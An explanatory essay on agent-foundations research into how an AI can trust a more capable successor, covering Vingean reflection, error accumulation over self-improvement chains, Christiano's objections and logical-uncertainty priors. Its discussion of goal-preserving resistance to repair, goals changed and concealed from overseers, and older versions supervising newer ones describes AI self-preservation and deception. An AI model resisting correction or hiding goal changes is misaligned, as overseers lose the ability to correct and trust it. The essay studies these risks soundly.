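# Formal proof as a stand-in for uncertain reasoning about more capable agents

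## What is the problem of trusting a more capable agent?

In AI research, an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. An agent may build another agent or rewrite its own program. In both cases the resulting agent is called a *successor*, and it may be better at choosing actions than its maker was. The maker has to decide whether to rely on the successor before running it, without knowing in detail what it will do.

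Researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised agents mathematically, took up this problem in the 2010s, chiefly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Their interest came from a guess about how very capable machines might arise. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought people would probably produce such a machine indirectly, by specifying a generally intelligent system that would then create or become something far more capable. The final system's reliability would depend on how well the first one had reasoned about what it was making.

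Trust of this sort was well founded in the case of the chess computer Deep Blue. IBM's engineers built it, and in 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, which none of them could have done. In *Vingean reflection*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that the programmers decided to run Deep Blue without knowing its moves or Kasparov's replies. They knew how it searched, and from that they reached a "well-justified but abstract belief" that it was trying to win.

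A competent reader of the code for a program that plays a game by searching ahead could tell whether it was built to win or to lose, without knowing any of the moves it would play. The program lists the legal moves, the replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the final positions with a formula that gives high marks to positions good for its own side, and it picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. If the sign of the formula were reversed, the same search would select moves that lead toward losing.

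An agent can face the same problem with its later self. Yudkowsky's example is a chess player who considers thinking for another minute. The player cannot know in advance what they will think of, or the extra minute would be pointless, but it would be foolish to continue if they were going to use that minute to try to lose. People make ordinary plans in much the same way, settling them down to some level of detail and leaving the rest to their later selves.

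Chess is an easy case, though, because the rules are few and the program can do nothing except play. Soares and Fallenstein contrast a military drone with an artificial general. Existing methods of program verification might establish that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Checking the behaviour of a machine that had to run an entire war would be a different problem altogether, because it would have far more freedom to act and far more ways to surprise its makers.

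### The Vingean principle

A maker cannot compute what a more capable successor would do in every situation the successor might meet. If it could, it could take the same actions itself and achieve just as much, so the successor would not be more capable.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this observation the Vingean principle in 2013, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for humans to predict agents smarter than themselves. Theorists use it as a rule that a model of trust in a smarter agent must not let the truster compute that agent's actions in advance. Reasoning about a smarter agent within that limit is called Vingean reflection.

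The argument depends on limited time. Given enough centuries, a clerk with pencil and paper could work out every one of Deep Blue's moves by hand, but not during a game against Kasparov. The principle also allows a good deal of prediction. Anyone who knows chess can guess that a strong program will usually recapture after losing its queen and that it will beat a beginner. But the maker does not have the full table that pairs each situation with an action.

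Some standard tools of decision-making need that table. One is backward induction, a method from game theory in which the analyst works out the best choice at the last decision in a game, treats that choice as fixed, and steps back to the decision before it. A maker that used the method on a successor would work out what the successor would choose in every situation it might face, and only then decide whether to build it. By that point the maker would have no further use for the successor. Soares and Fallenstein call backward induction a naive tool here because it has the maker simply check what the smarter agent would do, which misses the difficulty.

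Expected utility runs into the same trouble if the maker calculates it by listing the successor's actions. The expected utility of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. In a simple case, where the successor makes one observation and takes one action, the expected utility of building it is

EU(build) = Σₒ P(o) × U(o, π(o))

Here *o* runs over the observations the successor might make, P(*o*) is the probability of each, π(*o*) is the action the successor takes after observing *o*, and U is the value of taking that action in that situation. A successor with twenty yes-or-no sensors can make 2²⁰ observations, so the sum has a little over a million terms. For each term, the maker must find π(*o*) by doing the successor's thinking itself.

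The formula breaks the principle only if the agent evaluates it term by term. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) used a similar formula for an agent that considers rewriting itself. They did not assume that the agent ever evaluates its expected utility for a particular observation and action, only that it reasons about the definition. For instance, it might establish that for *every* observation the successor's action is at least as good as some safe default, such as doing nothing. The whole sum is then at least as large as it would be under the default, and the agent has learned this without knowing any of the successor's actions. Yudkowsky's rule is that a theory should mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, the logician's term for phrases such as "for every" and "there is".

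Classical decision theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that its ideal reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Such a reasoner can't know a definition without also knowing everything that follows from it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents who are part of the world they reason about, points out that if a logically omniscient agent knows its future actions will be rational, it also knows which optimal policy its future self will follow. Trusting its future self is then the same as predicting what that self will do, which leaves nothing for a separate theory of trust to describe.

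### Knowing a machine without knowing what it will do

Real reasoners are not logically omniscient, so they can know exactly how a thing works without knowing what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a black box that contains a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly elaborate contraption of parts such as ramps and levers. A ball enters the box through one chute and leaves through one of two others, say a top chute and a bottom chute.

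Suppose first that the reasoner does not know which machine is in the box. One candidate would send the ball to the top chute, another to the bottom. Ordinary probability theory handles this kind of ignorance about the world well. The reasoner assigns a probability to each candidate, and looking inside the box would show which one is there.

If the box instead has glass walls, the reasoner can study every part of the machine. Its construction determines where the ball will come out, but the chain of ramps and levers is too long to follow before the ball drops. Only more calculation would help, because the reasoner already has all the information. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Some authors now call it computational uncertainty. A poker player usually has both kinds of uncertainty, because the player cannot see the opponent's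 cards and may also be too slow to work out the odds that the visible cards imply.

We can be uncertain about a mathematical question without being ignorant of any physical fact. *Logical Uncertainty*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). The definition of pi determines the answer, but nobody has calculated that digit, so it still seems sensible to assign a probability of one half.

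MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on logical uncertainty, described a reasoner that knows a programming language and a program written in it but doesn't know what the program outputs. This is the case that matters most for successors. According to the announcement, most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, and as of January 2015 there was no satisfactory theory of how to reason under it.

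A maker may have written every line of its successor's code and still be unable to work out what the code will do, just as the reasoner in front of the glass box cannot follow the ball. An agent that reasoned perfectly under logical uncertainty would therefore reason well about its successors too, as Soares and Fallenstein grant. They treat successors as a separate problem because human designers make mistakes, and because a mistake at this point could do so much harm that the agent may need near certainty.

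### Formal systems and proofs

Proof is the established way to settle a claim about cases that nobody has checked individually. A formal system defines proof exactly. It has a precise language, axioms (the sentences it starts from), and rules of inference for deriving one sentence from others. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A machine can check the list line by line without understanding the subject, even if it could never have found the proof itself.

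Peano Arithmetic is the standard formal system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms govern addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and *n* + 1 has it whenever *n* does, then every number has it. For example, we can use induction to prove that a program that outputs *n* × *n* + *n* for each number *n* always outputs an even number. For 0 the output is 0, which is even. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 raises the output by 2*n* + 2, which is also even, so the output stays even. This short proof covers inputs larger than any that a computer will ever try.

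The language of Peano Arithmetic has no words for programs. It can express claims about them all the same, because a number can record what happens in a computation. Consider a program with these instructions: start with 1; as long as the number is 5 or less, double it and add 1; then output the number. The run goes 1, 3, 7 and stops. A single number can store this whole run in the exponents of successive primes:

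2¹ × 3³ × 5⁷ = 4,218,750

A number has only one factorisation into primes, so anyone can recover the list 1, 3, 7 from its exponents. "This program outputs 7" then becomes a statement about numbers alone: there is a number whose list of exponents begins with 1 and ends with 7, in which each later entry is twice the one before it plus 1, and every entry except the last is 5 or less. The statement is true because 4,218,750, which is 2¹ × 3³ × 5⁷, is such a number. The same method works for a realistic program, but each entry has to encode the contents of memory and the current line of code, so the numbers become enormous. Peano Arithmetic has no symbol for powers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to express them using only addition and multiplication.

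Soares and Fallenstein apply this to their box. There is a sentence of arithmetic that is true if and only if the machine drops the ball into the top chute, so uncertainty about the machine becomes uncertainty about whether that sentence is true. A claim about a successor's program can also be expressed as a sentence of arithmetic.

A proof is no more reliable than the formal system it is written in. A system is *sound* if it proves only true statements, and *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction. Every sound system is consistent, since true statements cannot contradict one another, but a consistent system can still be unsound. For example, a system whose only axiom is that the doubling program outputs 8, with no rules for tracing the program's steps, would never contradict itself but would still be wrong. Inconsistency is worse because, by the usual rules of logic, everything follows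 from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves both that a successor is safe and that it is not.

Soundness matters to an agent that builds a successor because the agent would naturally like to argue, "My successor reasons much as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so my successor's reasoning is sound too." Soares and Fallenstein present this as the way one would want an agent to reason, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle for an agent that tries to turn the argument into a proof.

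The problem is what kind of reasoning could justify a maker's trust in a successor whose choices it cannot foresee, and how far modelling the maker as a prover can stand in for that reasoning. In its *New report* on the paper *Vingean Reflection*, MIRI conceded that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defended using proofs because they seemed to be the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), for example, studies agents that maximise expected utility.

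## Why would such trust need near-certainty?

People rely on one another, and on most machines, with much less than certainty. The case for demanding more of an agent that approves a successor comes partly from the research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein and partly from an interview with Fallenstein a year earlier, MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). It has four premises:

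1. What the final system does depends on how well the first agent judges its successors.
2. The first agent makes that judgement under logical uncertainty.
3. If an agent wrongly approves a successor, nobody may be able to undo the mistake.
4. The approvals form a long chain, in which each agent approves the next.

So each approval must be very reliable. Soares and Fallenstein therefore suggested that agents "might use some form of extremely high-confidence reasoning" to check potentially dangerous changes, even if they used ordinary reasoning under logical uncertainty for most other questions.

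### What the first agent has to judge

The first agent directly approves only the second, which approves the third, and so on. The first agent therefore has to choose a successor that is itself a good judge of successors. A change that made the second agent faster but slightly careless about later changes might do no harm for several steps and then ruin everything after them. Demski and colleagues similarly think a desirable safety property is unlikely to persist by itself, because any argument that it will persist relies on other properties of the agent, which have to persist too.

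Soares and Fallenstein claimed that if a system improves itself far beyond human ability, its impact depends "entirely" on the original agent's reasoning about its changes. That is too strong if people or other machines keep inspecting the later versions, since they would have another chance to stop a bad successor. But nobody knows how much the inspections would help once the successor was far more capable than the inspectors.

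The drone and the artificial general show why the judgement is hard. Suppose one rule of engagement is that the drone never fires without an operator's confirmation. An engineer can turn this into a condition on the program: the variable that records the confirmation must be set whenever the instruction to fire runs. To check this, the engineer only has to examine the paths through the code that lead to that instruction, and doesn't need to know where the drone will fly or what it will see.

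There is no such condition for the general. It might be ordered to win the war with as few deaths as possible, and whether a campaign does that depends on how the enemy responds and what the general thinks of next. A general that never broke the rule about firing could still kill thousands of people by cutting off a city's water. A successor more capable than its maker resembles the general, and its maker has to judge it without following its plans to the end.

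Testing would be of limited help. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the best ones, was meant to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation of only the board's seemingly relevant features, so tests there would have given no warning.

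Another reason Fallenstein doubted that experiments could settle the matter was that an agent might make an early change whose important effects came only after it had spread through the solar system, and it couldn't simulate that future without already having a solar system's resources. Even where tests are possible, confirming a very low error rate takes an enormous number of them. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so it takes about three million trials without a failure to show with that confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

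### Whether anyone could undo a mistake

When engineers find a mistake in an ordinary program, they shut it down and edit the code. Soares and Fallenstein thought this might not work on a system smarter than its programmers, which could move to new hardware or build further agents of its own. It would also have a reason to resist. If a machine's goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, it would expect a repair that changed that goal to result in fewer digits.

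This incentive helps as long as the goals are right, because an agent with good goals has no reason to build a successor with bad ones. But once a mistake about goals has been made, the incentive does harm, because it gives each later agent a reason to pass the mistaken goal on.

An agent can recover from many mistakes. If a change makes it worse at recognising images, it will bump into things, notice the problem and want to fix it. Fallenstein expected that future systems might rely on experience in areas such as image processing, where they could recover from a mistake, but probably not for the code that checks whether later versions still have the same goals. The premise about irreversible mistakes is therefore most plausible for a narrow class of errors, those that change a system's goals without making it less competent.

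### How errors add up over a chain

The idea of a long chain goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that a machine able to improve machines could set off a feedback loop, the "intelligence explosion". Fallenstein spoke of "billions of rewrites". If each approval is wrong with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the probability that all of *n* approvals are right is

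(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The numbers below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured how often an agent would be wrong about its successors.

| Chance of error per approval | All of 30 right | All of 1,000 right | All of 1 billion right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 37% | almost never |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.997% | 99.9% | almost never |
| 1 in 100 billion | almost always | almost always | 99% |

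Even an error rate of 0.1% per decision gives about a 63% chance of at least one mistake over 1,000 decisions. The rate in the bottom row comes from Fallenstein, who told MIRI that an error rate below one in 100 billion would be enough for a 99% chance of success but was "not really necessary".

Near-certainty may not be necessary, partly because errors can be correlated. Suppose the agents all check their successors by the same method, and there is a 0.1% chance that the method has a blind spot that makes every approval wrong. Otherwise every approval is right. Each approval then has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the whole chain of 1,000 approvals is right 99.9% of the time. If the agents instead use ten methods for 100 approvals each, and each method has an independent 0.1% chance of such a blind spot, the whole chain is right about 99% of the time.

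Near-certainty is also less necessary if later agents can correct mistakes. Suppose again that errors are independent and occur in 0.1% of approvals, but later agents find and reverse 90% of them before the damage is permanent. The rate of permanent errors is then 0.01%, and a chain of 1,000 approvals has about a 90% chance of avoiding them. If later agents reverse 99.9% of the mistakes, that chance rises to about 99.9%, the same as if agents erred once in a million approvals with no correction.

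We can't simply add these two benefits together, because a later agent with the same blind spot as the agent that made a mistake won't notice the mistake. Correlation makes it more likely that a chain contains no errors, but it also makes any errors harder to catch.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested studying the problem with martingales. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose a gambler has £99 and bets £1 at a time on a fair coin, stopping at £100 or at nothing. The chance of ruin is 1%, however many tosses the game takes. Similarly, a chain of agents might take some risk at every step and still have only a small chance of ever failing.

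Fallenstein accepted that this would allow slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but thought an agent would still need extremely high confidence at most steps. The gambler's game supports this reply. No toss can ruin a gambler who has £2 or more, so nearly every loss leaves some money to recover with. Also, if the chance of an irreversible failure over a billion steps is to stay below 1%, the chance that the first such failure happens at a given step must *average* less than one in 100 billion. This limit on the average holds even if correlation concentrates the risk in a few steps.

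### Christiano's objection

The main case against treating this as a special problem comes from *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital. He imagines an agent, A, that shares our values and estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do. A is considering building another agent, B. How much good B would do is one such quantity, so A will estimate it as well as we would, without predictably guessing too high or too low. If the stakes are too high for A's level of confidence, A will recognise this and wait.

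A careful agent might be right to refuse every risky change, yet fall behind less careful competitors while it waits. Christiano answers that an agent that reasons as well as people do is also as good as people at engineering reliable systems, so its designers could give it this problem to solve. He guessed that researchers save little time by doing the work in advance.

Recent work gives some support to the idea that a capable agent would be cautious. In *AI will not want to self improve*, Salib (2026) argues that AI systems able to improve themselves will probably fear more capable systems, for much the same reasons that people do, and so will try to avoid self-improvement. But Salib allows that some of them could be unable to recognise the danger. Christiano's A can't have this defect, because he assumed its judgement is as good as ours on every question. A real system, however, might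 be excellent at writing code and poor at foreseeing the code's consequences.

Christiano also thought that talk of "billions" of changes was misleading. He argued that bugs are not catastrophic until machines do most of the work of designing AI, and that after that point a few large improvements make the earlier work obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14, and 53 would multiply it by about a million. He suggested that even in the most extreme case we should think of "tens" of changes.

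The count depends on how much goes into each change. With improvements of 0.1%, the same fourteenfold gain would take about 2,600 steps. Christiano answers that developers can collect small changes and release them together. While they wait for a 30% improvement to accumulate, they work at the old speed, which is at least 1/1.3, or 77%, of the speed they could have had. A large package has more places where an error could go unnoticed, but he points out that ordinary software updates also contain many small features and that failures among related changes are highly correlated.

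*Christiano's most important claim is that only a specific kind of error is dangerous.* Such an error has to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goal, and the resulting system has to be motivated to hide the change. He thought it was probably much easier to avoid this kind of bug than to avoid all bugs. In the earlier illustration, if 0.1% of approvals contain an error but only one error in a thousand is of this kind, then one approval in a million contains a dangerous error.

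He expected the older version of a system to catch many of the remaining errors by watching the new one at work. Several different supervisors would be unlikely to fail in the same unforeseen situation. This is true only if their errors are largely independent, yet he expected the failures of related changes to be highly correlated. Both could be true, but supervisors that are all slightly different versions of one system may well miss the same errors.

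Watching also takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the "generation time" of self-improvement, which is the time one pass through the feedback loop takes. In the most explosive case, where growth heads towards infinity at a definite date, the generation time has to shrink rapidly towards zero, so older versions would have less and less time to observe each new one. The paper also finds that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models had suggested, so Christiano's supervisors might have longer than the worst case implies.

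### Errors that might last

Christiano considered how a mistake could become permanent. When people design an AI, they at least implicitly decide what it accepts as valid reasoning. If they leave out a good pattern of reasoning, the first agent may treat that pattern as an error and design successors that reject it too. He doubted this would happen, because a system trying to make accurate predictions will tend to adopt whatever patterns lead to them, just as it would accept a law of nature.

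This is a good answer for patterns of reasoning, but not for goals. A system that reasons badly will make false predictions and can learn from them, but one that has acquired the wrong goal may predict everything correctly, so nothing in its experience would reveal the mistake.

Most people keep roughly the same values through decades of learning and change, which seems to show that ordinary judgement can be good enough. Christiano observed that people have no built-in axiom telling them to trust themselves, and that whatever trust they have in themselves comes from seeing how trustworthy they are. Fallenstein thought this evidence was weak because people change so little. Nobody can yet redesign their own brain, and the changes people do make are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chimpanzee. Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview for MIRI, gave himself as an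 example. He had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, but his brain had kept the same basic way of learning from rewards. A person's record of good judgement comes from a mind whose design has stayed the same, so it provides little evidence about an agent that changes its design at every step.

### What the disagreement depends on

Soares and Fallenstein's concession about perfect reasoners grants much of Christiano's argument, but they still wanted a separate check on how a real agent reasons about its successors. An agent could pass a general check and fail this one. Suppose it makes 10,000 judgements, each with 99% confidence, and 100 of them are about successors. It gets 9,870 of the other 9,900 right, but only 30 of the 100 about successors. Overall it is right 99% of the time, which matches its confidence. Christiano's A could not be like this, because he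 assumed it was a good judge of every question, but the designers of a real agent would have to check whether theirs was.

Soares and Fallenstein agreed that early systems smarter than people might help to design safer ones, if people could trust their research. But they thought it unsafe to delegate any AI problem to a highly intelligent agent that had an incentive to deceive its programmers. They also thought it risky to delegate an important task before understanding exactly what the task was. Probability theory, for example, lets people ask a machine for better approximations to ideal probabilistic reasoning. Without it, they could only ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would find it much harder to tell whether the machine had done what was needed.

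In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, which was considering a grant to MIRI, had reviewers assess some of MIRI's papers. One reviewer sided with Christiano but allowed that others could reasonably disagree. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed with most of the review. He guessed that the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to make smarter-than-human systems serve human interests without a principled understanding of how they reason. He was also more hopeful than the funder's advisers that basic research could change which kind of system people built first.

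The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether a mistaken approval can be reversed. Christiano's smaller number of changes makes the required confidence less extreme, but if no mistake can be undone, even 30 independent approvals need an error rate of about one in 3,000 each to have a 99% chance of all being correct. If older versions reliably notice a changed goal and can still reverse it, ordinary good judgement may be enough. Christiano expected such errors to be rare and hard to hide. Soares was much more pessimistic about making very capable systems safe when nobody understands how they reason. Neither had observed a system far more capable than its makers.

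## Why does ordinary probability theory not cover it?

A maker that claims to be 99.99% confident in its successor needs a standard for judging whether that number is reasonable. Probability theory provides one for uncertainty about the physical world, but not for uncertainty about a successor whose code the maker already has, because the theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows.

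*Logical Uncertainty* points out that a reasoner who learns from evidence by Bayes' rule has to know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and therefore what each hypothesis implies. A reasoner who knows how the machine in the glass box is built, but hasn't traced the ball's path, lacks one of the probabilities the rule needs.

### Coherent probabilities

To apply probability to logical facts, theorists assign a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, call such an assignment coherent with a formal system, such as Peano Arithmetic, if it meets two conditions:

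1. If the system proves A, then P(A) = 1.
2. If the system proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Every system of this kind proves both "A or not A" and "not (A and not A)", so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. If the system refutes A (proves "not A"), then P(A) = 0. A coherent reasoner is therefore certain that every theorem is true and every refutable sentence is false, which is called logical omniscience.

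A more innocent-looking rule has the same effect as condition 1, which may seem simply to assume omniscience. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) lists among the usual axioms that if A logically implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Suppose a reasoner is certain of each axiom of Peano Arithmetic. Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, so the reasoner is also certain that all the axioms in the proof are true together. Those axioms imply the theorem, so its probability must also be 1, however long the proof is.

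In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman showed that a coherent probability distribution always amounts to a set of weights, adding up to 1, on the complete and consistent theories that extend the system. A theory is complete if, for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it. All of these theories contain every theorem of the system, so a theorem has probability 1 and a refutable sentence has probability 0. Only sentences that the system can neither prove nor refute can have a probability in between.

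Any claim about the output of a program that stops can be proved or disproved, because a record of the run serves as a proof. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* illustrates the difficulty with the googolth digit of pi. Someone who has seen many digits of pi, and noticed that all ten digits turn up about equally often, would sensibly give a 10% probability that this one is a 7. But a program could eventually print the digit, so Peano Arithmetic either proves that it is a 7 or proves that it isn't, and a coherent distribution has to give the claim a probability of 1 or 0.

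The sensible reasoner gives a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, as they should, because exactly one of the sentences is true. The only thing wrong with them is that one should be 1 and the others 0, and nobody can correct that without calculating the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore treat a coherent distribution as the final state of a reasoner who could think forever.

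One of the Open Philanthropy Project's advisers objected that MIRI had misidentified the cause of these extreme values, which is coherence, and that a probability distribution over sentences doesn't have to be coherent. Soares agreed. One can label one variable "A" and another "not A" and let them vary independently. But such a distribution doesn't help with reasoning about A, so a useful theory has to weaken coherence without abandoning it.

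### Betting against a faster calculator

The best-known argument for coherence is about betting. Hosni and Landes date Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti's work on it to the late 1920s. The argument treats P(A) as the price, in pounds, at which a person is willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if A is true. If someone prices both "it will snow tomorrow" and "it will not snow tomorrow" at 60p, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for £1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the bettor loses 20p whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

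A bookmaker can also exploit prices that ignore an implication. If the bettor values "it will snow" at 50p but "it will snow or rain" at only 30p, the bookmaker sells them the snow ticket, buys the snow-or-rain ticket and keeps 20p. If it snows, both tickets pay £1 and the payments cancel. If it only rains, the bookmaker makes another £1. Prices allow a Dutch book exactly when they break the laws of probability.

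Suppose the googolth digit of pi is 4. A bettor who pays 10p for a ticket on 7 is then certain to lose the money, because no other outcome is mathematically possible. Taken literally, the argument therefore implies that the 10% estimate is irrational.

In the weather examples, however, the bookmaker needed only the bettor's price list, and the bettor could have found the mistake by reading the same list. To exploit the price of the ticket on 7, the bookmaker has to know the digit. A bookmaker with no more computing power than the bettor can't tell whether to buy or sell the ticket. Losing to a bookmaker with a much faster computer is like losing a bet to someone who has already seen the race. The loss shows that the bookmaker knew more, but not that the bettor's price was unreasonable.

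Choosing 0 or 1 without doing the calculation would make matters worse. Suppose a reasoner is certain that none of 100 far-off digits is a 7. For each digit, it would happily sell a 1p ticket that pays £1 if the digit is a 7. The sales would bring in £1, but about ten tickets would pay out, costing the reasoner about £10. Charging 10p per ticket would roughly break even. So the 10p price is better, even though it is incoherent, unless the bettor can calculate the digits.

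### Relaxing the rules

*Logical Induction* (2016) reports that the statistician I. J. Good had recognised by 1950 that coherence requires omniscience. It credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with an early response, in 1967, which explored approximate coherence and weaker versions of the Dutch book criteria. On this approach, a reasoner has to respect an implication only after discovering it. Someone may give A a probability of 0.5 and B 0.3 even though A implies B, as long as they correct the numbers when they learn of the implication.

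This permits the 10% estimate for the digit of pi, but it also permits 90%, because it puts few limits on what a reasoner may believe before finding a proof.

Daniel Garber, another philosopher, came to the problem in 1983 from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known of for decades. This seemed to strongly support his theory. But the oddity was already certain, so updating on it should not have changed the theory's probability. Garber answered that Einstein had learned a logical fact, that the theory implied the oddity. To model this, Garber added sentences of the form "A implies B" to the reasoner's language as separate items, which could have probabilities between 0 and 1. Learning that one was true could then raise the probability of the theory.

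Garber's reasoner still had to know everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", which can take an impractical amount of calculation. His rules also did little to settle how probable an implication should be before anyone had proved it.

### Priors over sentences

A reasoner needs a prior, a set of probabilities to start from. Soares and Fallenstein suggested that a limited reasoner could treat any assignment of truth values as possible until it finds a contradiction. "The ball leaves by the top chute" and "the ball leaves by the bottom chute" would both stay open until the reasoner had traced enough of the machine to rule one of them out.

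In 2012 Abram Demski proposed a prior based on building a theory at random. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes the procedure, which draws sentences one at a time from a distribution that gives every sentence a nonzero probability, and rejects any that are inconsistent with those already accepted. If it ran forever, it would produce a complete and consistent theory. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it is eventually accepted.

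No program can calculate these probabilities exactly, because no program can always determine whether a set of sentences is consistent. But a program can approximate them by searching for contradictions, and its estimates converge to the right values as the search continues.

But convergence alone is a weak guarantee. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a program could give a claim any probability until it finds a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. If the claim is about a computation, the first reasonable estimate might arrive only after someone has run the computation, which would be too late for a maker that has to decide whether to run its successor.

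Demski's prior also has trouble with Peano Arithmetic. The principle of induction covers every property of numbers, but the language of Peano Arithmetic cannot express "for every property". Peano Arithmetic therefore has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property that its language can express. If a naive prior treats these axioms as independent and gives each a probability of 0.99, the probability that the first 100 are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability falls to about 0.004% for the first 1,000 and to zero for all of them.

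According to Soares, Demski's prior assigns probability zero to Peano Arithmetic because it treats the induction axioms independently. A reasoner who starts with this prior can never accept Peano Arithmetic, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The designers could add the axioms by hand, but the reasoner would have the same problem with any other system they left out that has infinitely many axioms.

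*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a remedy that Demski, Fallenstein and Scott Garrabrant found. It draws random programs instead of random sentences and treats whatever each program prints as a list of claims. A single finite program can print all the induction axioms. If that program is 1,000 bits long, its chance of being drawn first is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Because this chance is above zero, evidence can raise it.

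### Learning general laws from examples

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) wanted a prior that could also learn general laws from examples. They used a condition that goes back to Gaifman, which requires the probability that every number has some property to equal the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that all the numbers from 0 to *n* have it. They proved that some priors meet this condition and allow learning in the limit.

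Gaifman's condition is extremely demanding for arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a finite calculation proves each instance, so a distribution coherent with Peano Arithmetic gives probability 1 to every finite set of instances. Gaifman's condition then requires the distribution to give the conjecture itself probability 1, even if it has no proof.

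The same reasoning applies to claims such as "this program eventually stops on every input". If the claim is true, running the program proves each instance, so the claim gets probability 1. If it is false, it gets probability 0 by a similar argument. A method that approximated these probabilities would therefore converge to the right answer for every program. Computability theory shows that no such method exists, however long it runs.

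Soares and Fallenstein credit Will Sawin and Demski with the proof that the prior of Hutter and colleagues cannot be computably approximated. Sawin and Demski's report came out of a July 2013 workshop, and MIRI released it in December 2014. It considers computable reasoners that, after seeing enough examples, become certain of every true statement like Goldbach's conjecture, where a calculation can check each instance. Given some plausible coherence properties, such a reasoner must end up giving very low probabilities to some short true statements of the form "for every number there is another such that …". So no computable prior can have every property that looks desirable.

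Simple priors can also go wrong as the reasoner learns new proofs. Suppose A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2. A proof that A implies B rules out the case in which A is true and B is false, so the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. After proofs that A implies each of ten such sentences, the probability of A is 1/1,025. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* builds on this effect to show how someone who chooses which true implications to reveal can drive a sentence's probability as low as they like. *An Untrollable Mathematician* later reported that Sam Eisenstat had found a prior and an update method that resist this manipulation and still converge to a coherent distribution.

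### Two partial successes in 2016

By 2016, researchers at MIRI had distinguished two abilities a good reasoner should have. It should respect logical relations between claims before it can prove them, and it should learn from how often similar claims have been true.

Inductive coherence, the title property of the paper by Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, concerns logical relations. Suppose a fast program writes out an endless list of pairs of sentences, and the two sentences in each pair are provably equivalent. An inductively coherent process must give the two sentences of a pair almost the same probability once it is far enough down the list, even if the proofs grow too quickly for anyone to find them in time. It must also learn in this way that certain claims exclude each other, such as "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number".

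A version of the prior that draws random programs achieves this. Sooner or later the process draws a program that prints only true statements of equivalence. Any program that contradicts it also contradicts the axioms, so a long enough search for contradictions removes the contradicting program and keeps the correct one. The search takes exponential time or worse. When a reviewer raised this, Soares replied that the aim was an ideal model rather than a practical algorithm, and that earlier ideal models of induction could not be computed at all.

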